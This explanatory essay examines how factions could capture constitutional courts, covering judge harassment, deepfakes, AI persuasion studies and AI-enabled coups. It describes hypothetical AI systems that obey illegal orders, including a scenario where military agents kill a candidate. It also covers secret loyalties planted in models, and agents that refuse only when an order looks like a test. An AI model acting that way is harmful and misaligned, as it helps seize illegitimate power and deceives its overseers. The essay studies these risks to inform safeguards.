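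Most people who send threats probably have no connection to any government. But judges in the New York University and Berkeley study blamed much of the increase on officials' personal attacks and the spread of those attacks on social media. President Trump has called a judge who ruled against him "crooked". A White House spokeswoman replied that such opinions are free expression and that the administration cares deeply about judges' safety. A politician who names a judge in front of millions of followers can predict that a few of them will make threats without being asked, which makes the politician's responsibility very hard to prove.

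### What AI has changed so far

There are a few documented cases of synthetic audio and video of judges. In 2024 Lauren Peffer, a candidate for a judgeship in Florida, told a newspaper's editorial board that recent revelations had exposed an image crisis in the state's judiciary. When the board asked for more, she sent a link to what seemed to be a phone call in which two state Supreme Court justices criticised a chief judge. The formal charges against her, published by Florida Courts, describe an 18-minute recording on a website connected with a former court employee. According to the charges as quoted by WFTV, the recording was fabricated, "likely" by computer manipulation or generative AI. She won the election. In October 2026 the state Supreme Court approved a 30-day suspension, according to *Fla. Judge Suspended For 30 Days Over Bogus Recording* (Bolado, 2026).

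Peffer, a lawyer running for judge, shared the recording without checking it properly, and the disciplinary case took two years. She did not make the recording, and there is no evidence that it won her the election.

A fake can also hurt a judge without fooling anyone. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York who was working on rules for fake audio and video in court revealed that he had been the subject of one. *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* (Overley, 2026) reports that the AI video showed him as a maniacal Nazi who had sent an executive to prison "for being a Republican". Few viewers would take it for real footage, but it was more lifelike than anything a cartoonist could have made in an afternoon.

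No one has measured automated harassment of judges. The Marshals Service has no separate category for threats that AI systems wrote or sent, and published accounts of the calls to McConnell and others do not establish that machines made any of them. Harassment by phone call and pizza delivery was possible long before language models. A reasonable forecast is that AI will let one person send thousands of differently worded messages, which would be harder to filter and to trace to a single sender.

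According to ruleoflaw.pl, people working for Ziobro used a system called Hermes to run searches on judges from Iustitia and Themis, another critical association, and on journalists who had written about the smear affair. No public record shows a government using AI to profile judges in this way, but language models could plausibly do it much faster. A judge's rulings, speeches, property records and relatives' social media posts are often public, and reading them all used to take a team weeks. A faction could use the resulting profile to predict the judge's votes or find something embarrassing.

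### Protections and what they cost

The US Marshals Service runs one programme through which American judges can have their personal details removed from the internet and another that pays for home security systems, according to Fix the Court's *What We Can Learn From Recent FOIAs to the U.S. Marshals Service* (2026). A 2022 law named after Daniel Anderl also authorises grants to states and local governments that protect judges' data. Congress provided $7.5 million for these grants in fiscal 2026, which the Federal Bar Association considers too little in its *FBA CHD 2026 Talking Points and FAQs* (2026).

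The public loses almost nothing when a judge's home address is removed from public records, but it would lose a great deal if the judge's property and investments were hidden. In 2021 reporters used financial disclosures to show that more than a hundred US federal judges had heard cases involving companies whose shares they or their families owned. In 2019 France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide. The ban makes it riskier for companies to sell profiles of judges, but it also stops researchers from showing that a particular judge rejects nearly every asylum claim. It would hardly deter a faction that is prepared to threaten judges.

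Physical protection mainly costs money. The U.S. federal courts asked for $920.9 million for courthouse security in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Seek More Funds to Defend Federal Judges From Threats* (2026). Courts can screen visitors and still keep hearings open. It is harder to decide who should employ the guards. The Marshals Service belongs to the Justice Department, so judges depend on the executive for their safety while reviewing its actions. The Brennan Center suggests a commission to study moving judicial security to the courts. Colombia shows the danger of relying on the executive, because its intelligence agency, the DAS, also supplied bodyguards to people under threat.

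Prosecuting threats against judges more often would also help. NYU School of Law's *NYU’s Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026) notes that federal law already forbids these threats but prosecutors rarely bring cases.

Courts can answer a false claim quickly if somebody has the job of doing so. The 300 German professors published their protest too late, three days after the coalition had called off the vote. American judges have traditionally kept quiet, but in February 2026 their ethics committee confirmed that they may speak publicly for judicial independence and offer a "measured defense" of colleagues, according to CREW's *The judiciary is reasserting its constitutional authority*. However, a judge who argues with politicians in public starts to sound like a politician, and the losing side in the next case may ask whether the judge had already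 taken a position. A court spokesperson who corrects only factual errors would avoid most of this problem.

Some courts hide who decided a case, or how each judge voted. Peru tried terrorism suspects before anonymous judges in the 1990s. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in 1999 that this violated the right to an impartial tribunal, because defendants cannot object to a judge's conflict of interest if they do not know who the judge is. Mexico's rule allowing anonymous judges in organised crime cases has the same defect.

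A collective opinion is less drastic. The Court of Justice of the European Union names the judges who heard a case but publishes a single judgment without votes or dissents, so an angry crowd cannot tell which judges to blame. A constitutional court under threat could reasonably adopt this practice, but the public would lose information. Hans Raj Khanna's dissent on the detainees in India would have stayed private, and outsiders could no longer check whether a president's appointees always vote for the president. Nor would the secrecy protect judges from an intelligence agency that taps their phones, since it could still learn how each of them voted.

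## What a large AI advantage would change

The factions in the earlier cases depended on voters, legislators, lawyers who found gaps in the rules, judges who went along, and officials and police who carried out decisions. A faction with a large AI advantage might need fewer of these people. It would still have to win enough votes, change the court, obtain favourable rulings, and get officials to carry out those rulings or ignore unfavourable ones. No such faction has tried to take over a constitutional court, so any account of how one would fare combines evidence from experiments and past takeovers with guesses about future AI systems.

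### Winning enough votes

Parties have always been limited by how many people their canvassers and advertisements could reach and persuade. The best evidence that AI loosens this limit comes from a study first published in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

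The researchers set up the contest to help the human debaters perform well. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
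| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

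In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. They could no longer detect any effect on donations either. The participants were also paid to have these conversations, and few voters will give a campaign 14 minutes of attention without being paid.

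The researchers did not measure votes, so the effect on an election is a guess. Suppose a party held such conversations with a fifth of all voters just before polling day, and one in twenty switched to it from its main rival. The party would gain one percentage point and its rival would lose one, which could decide a close election. That shift would rarely produce a two-thirds majority under proportional representation, but it might under Hungary's electoral system, which favours the winner.

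If the rival party used equally good AI, much of the gain would probably cancel out. But the researchers point out that the companies that build AI systems can decide which positions the systems argue for. A faction allied with the leading company could therefore have an advantage even if every party could buy the same product.

### Changing the court

Attempts to take over courts have rarely failed for lack of clever lawyers. PiS in Poland and the Socialists in Spain found lawful ways to control a court without AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system given the world's financial data and laws, and told to maximise profit legally, would find loopholes that nobody else would notice. A faction could use such a system to look for other lawful ways to control a court, and it might find some.

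The wait for vacancies slowed lawful takeovers of courts, and AI cannot make a judge's term end sooner. Rules on tenure and the number of seats should therefore remain fairly effective against a faction with an AI advantage, as long as it obeys them.

The wait for court seats to fall vacant may protect less if everything else speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI capable of doing research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It compares the effect on human decision-making to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If that forecast is right, a faction might gain overwhelming power by other means long before enough seats opened up.

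### Obtaining favourable rulings

Judges sometimes surprise the people who appoint them. One of the three Colombian judges from Álvaro Uribe's lists voted against his third term. A model trained on candidates' judgments, lectures and articles might predict their votes better than party officials can, so a faction choosing judges would be surprised less often. This is an inference, and the predictions would be least reliable in the cases that matter most, because few candidates have written about what they would do in a coup. AI might also make it easier to harass judges, although nobody has measured this.

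A less obvious way to capture a court is through the software its judges use. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that AI could come to play a large part in interpreting laws and even deciding cases. If a court relied on one research tool, whoever controlled the tool could make it leave out inconvenient precedents, and the judges might sincerely believe the law favoured the government. A court could reduce this risk by using tools from competing suppliers and having clerks check the results.

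### The people who carry out orders

Suppose a court rules that a president may not run for a third term. A clerk has to publish the ruling, election officials have to keep the president's name off the ballot, and police may have to protect the judges from a crowd. A president who wants to defy the court needs many of the same people to do the opposite, and each of them can refuse.

South Korea shows how much the willingness of soldiers and police to follow orders can matter. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. An army commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, which Yoon denied. Soldiers broke into the building but did not clear the chamber, and 190 members voted to end martial law. Yoon gave way within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April,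 it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Officials sometimes comply. German civil servants carried out the Enabling Act of 1933, and Salvadoran police escorted the new constitutional judges into their building in 2021. But a plan that needs many people can easily fail even if each is likely to obey. If it needs twenty officials and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If software that always follows instructions replaces seventeen of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

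These numbers are only an illustration. A government can often replace an official who refuses, and people's decisions depend on what their colleagues do. A whole regiment can refuse because its colonel did, while a few early arrests can scare everyone else into obeying.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Anyone who has seized power in the past has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI systems can do their work, a very small group could seize power without them. They describe three ways this might happen:

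- A head of government could staff the army and the ministries with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly build a loyalty into its systems, which might pass it on when they help to develop their successors.
- A small group could keep the systems that are best at hacking, weapons design and planning for itself.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting to seize power. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If a government treats its population too badly, the police and soldiers drawn from that population may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. As AI takes over this work, the government depends less on its people, even if each ministry adopted AI only to save money. Their closest real example is the oil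 state, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

These arguments are about the future. No country has yet replaced most of its officials or soldiers with AI, though some governments may want to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a US official who told The Washington Post that the end goal of Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive was to replace the human workforce with machines. The paper calls AI systems that would carry out illegal orders "AI henchmen". In one of its scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent, an order that a human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

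A large AI advantage could let a president defy even an independent court. In a country whose constitution has an eternity clause protecting elections, parliament might pass an amendment that postpones the next election indefinitely. All fifteen judges, whom no politician can remove, could annul it the same day, and the president could ignore them. In the past, he would then have depended on the election commission not to hold the vote and on the army to clear the streets. If AI systems keep the voter rolls, publish the official journal, watch the opposition and direct the drones, he depends mainly on those systems following his instructions.

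The eternity clause would also lose one of its purposes, which is to help officials recognise illegal orders. Recognising an illegal order only helps if the official is a person who might care that it is illegal, or a machine built to refuse it.

### What might still stop the faction

A party with advanced AI may face other parties, courts and newspapers whose AI is nearly as good. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI powerful enough to let a country dominate others would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home. But they think a country would gain this dominance only if AI's military value jumped very quickly, because rivals could otherwise keep up. The same probably applies to parties within a country. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

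Equal access to AI would help most with campaigns and litigation. An opposition party could draft a petition in an hour, and a court could read thousands of pages before new judges took their seats. But a quick ruling did not keep El Salvador's judges in office, because the police obeyed the Assembly. A governing party also decides which systems the police and ministries use, and access to good AI would not give the opposition control of those systems.

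Capturing a court is also hard to hide. Salvadorans could follow the dismissals as they happened, and Hungarians could read each amendment that Fidesz passed. Publicity did not prevent either takeover, but it eventually let Hungarian voters respond. Preparations for an AI-enabled takeover might be less visible. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and warn that a company could gather power this way without outsiders noticing. The public might therefore see judges being dismissed but not know what the faction could do next.

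Finally, large organisations still need people. The AI agents O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind do what a person can do at a computer, so they could run a payroll or an official journal but could not guard a gate. Soldiers and police on the street may therefore keep their power to refuse orders longer than clerks. That is some comfort, but much of the work of carrying out or defying a court order is done in offices. A government can keep a candidate off the ballot, stop a judge's salary or delay a judgment's publication without sending anyone into the street.

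### AI built to refuse

The most direct remedy is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to design agents that comply. Such an agent would serve the person instructing it, but only within the law. They think this matters most in government, because officials and the state often have immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before giving agents any public power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

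A government could test an AI agent by giving it a fake order to delete opposition voters from the register and seeing whether it refuses. But *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI systems often find ways to score well on a test without doing what the testers wanted. An agent might refuse only when the order looks like a test. Many such questions remain open, and more than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

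An even harder problem is that many takeovers are legal. Fidesz had the votes for nearly everything it did to Hungary's Constitutional Court, so a law-abiding AI system would have helped. In El Salvador, such a system might have refused to help dismiss the judges in May 2021, but after the new judges ruled in September, it would have had to treat Nayib Bukele's re-election as lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the general worry that AI systems might follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Such a system would help a majority repeal an eternity clause in two steps.

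AI companies already publish rules for their systems. O'Keefe and colleagues quote OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models, which tells them to choose the response least associated with illegal activity. The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 goes beyond obeying the law. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning, which resembles that of *AI-Enabled Coups*, is that people who seize power illegitimately have needed help from many others, and that Claude should refuse as those people could have. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold the powerful to account.

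This rule could catch a takeover that is technically legal, which a simple duty to obey the law would miss. But it also lets a private company decide what counts as legitimate. Reasonable people disagreed about whether Hungary's new majority was right to remove President Sulyok in 2026, and an AI model would have to take a side or find a way to avoid taking one. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models. The company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, and governments are the customers most likely to want specialised models.

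A published rule also shows only what a company intends, and a government may push for something else. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on some military uses of Claude. *A Three-Body Problem*, by orlisanto, reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, and that a federal judge blocked the designation on 26 March. A government that dislikes one supplier's refusals can therefore look for another supplier or train its own model. Anthropic could challenge the designation before an independent judge, which a company in a country with a captured court could not do.

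If the refusals work, however, they could be a stronger check than human conscience. A government can replace a colonel who refuses, but if every ministry uses copies of the same model, the copies may all refuse at once. That uniformity also makes a flaw much more dangerous, because anyone who found a way around one copy's refusal could use it on all of them.

### When two bodies each claim to be the lawful court

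A duty to obey the courts is not enough when people disagree about which court is lawful, as they do about the rival leaderships of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. Suppose an AI system runs a country's official journal, and on the same morning two groups of judges each send it a judgment in the name of the constitutional court. One allows the president to run again, and the other forbids it. None of the published proposals described above offers a full answer, but there are several possibilities.

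The system could follow the government that operates it. This is simple, but it makes the government the judge of its own case, which constitutional review is meant to prevent.

It could follow whichever judges held office before the dispute began. That would have been right in El Salvador, where the old judges had a much better claim than the replacements the Assembly chose. But the same rule would help a faction that had already filled the court, because it would protect the captured court from any attempt at repair.

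An AI system could study the law and decide for itself who is right in a dispute over a constitutional amendment or the court reviewing it. It may become a better constitutional lawyer than most professors, but professors who agree on the facts still disagree about such cases. If every ministry used the same model, its opinion would settle the dispute in all of them at once, and the model would in effect become the country's highest court.

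The safest course for the system is probably to avoid steps that are hard to reverse. It could publish both judgments with a note that their status is disputed, keep paying both groups of judges, and refuse to help arrest anyone or lock anyone out. The Venice Commission gave Poland similar advice about the rulings of irregular panels.

But waiting can also favour one side, because the ballots for a Sunday election have to be printed beforehand, with or without the president's name. Legislators could prepare for this by requiring signatures from several people in different institutions before any AI system may print ballots, publish the constitutional court's judgments, arrest a judge or a member of parliament, or send police into a court. This would be slower, and the signatories might still be cowardly or partisan, but a president who wanted to ignore the court would at least need the consent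 of people who could refuse.
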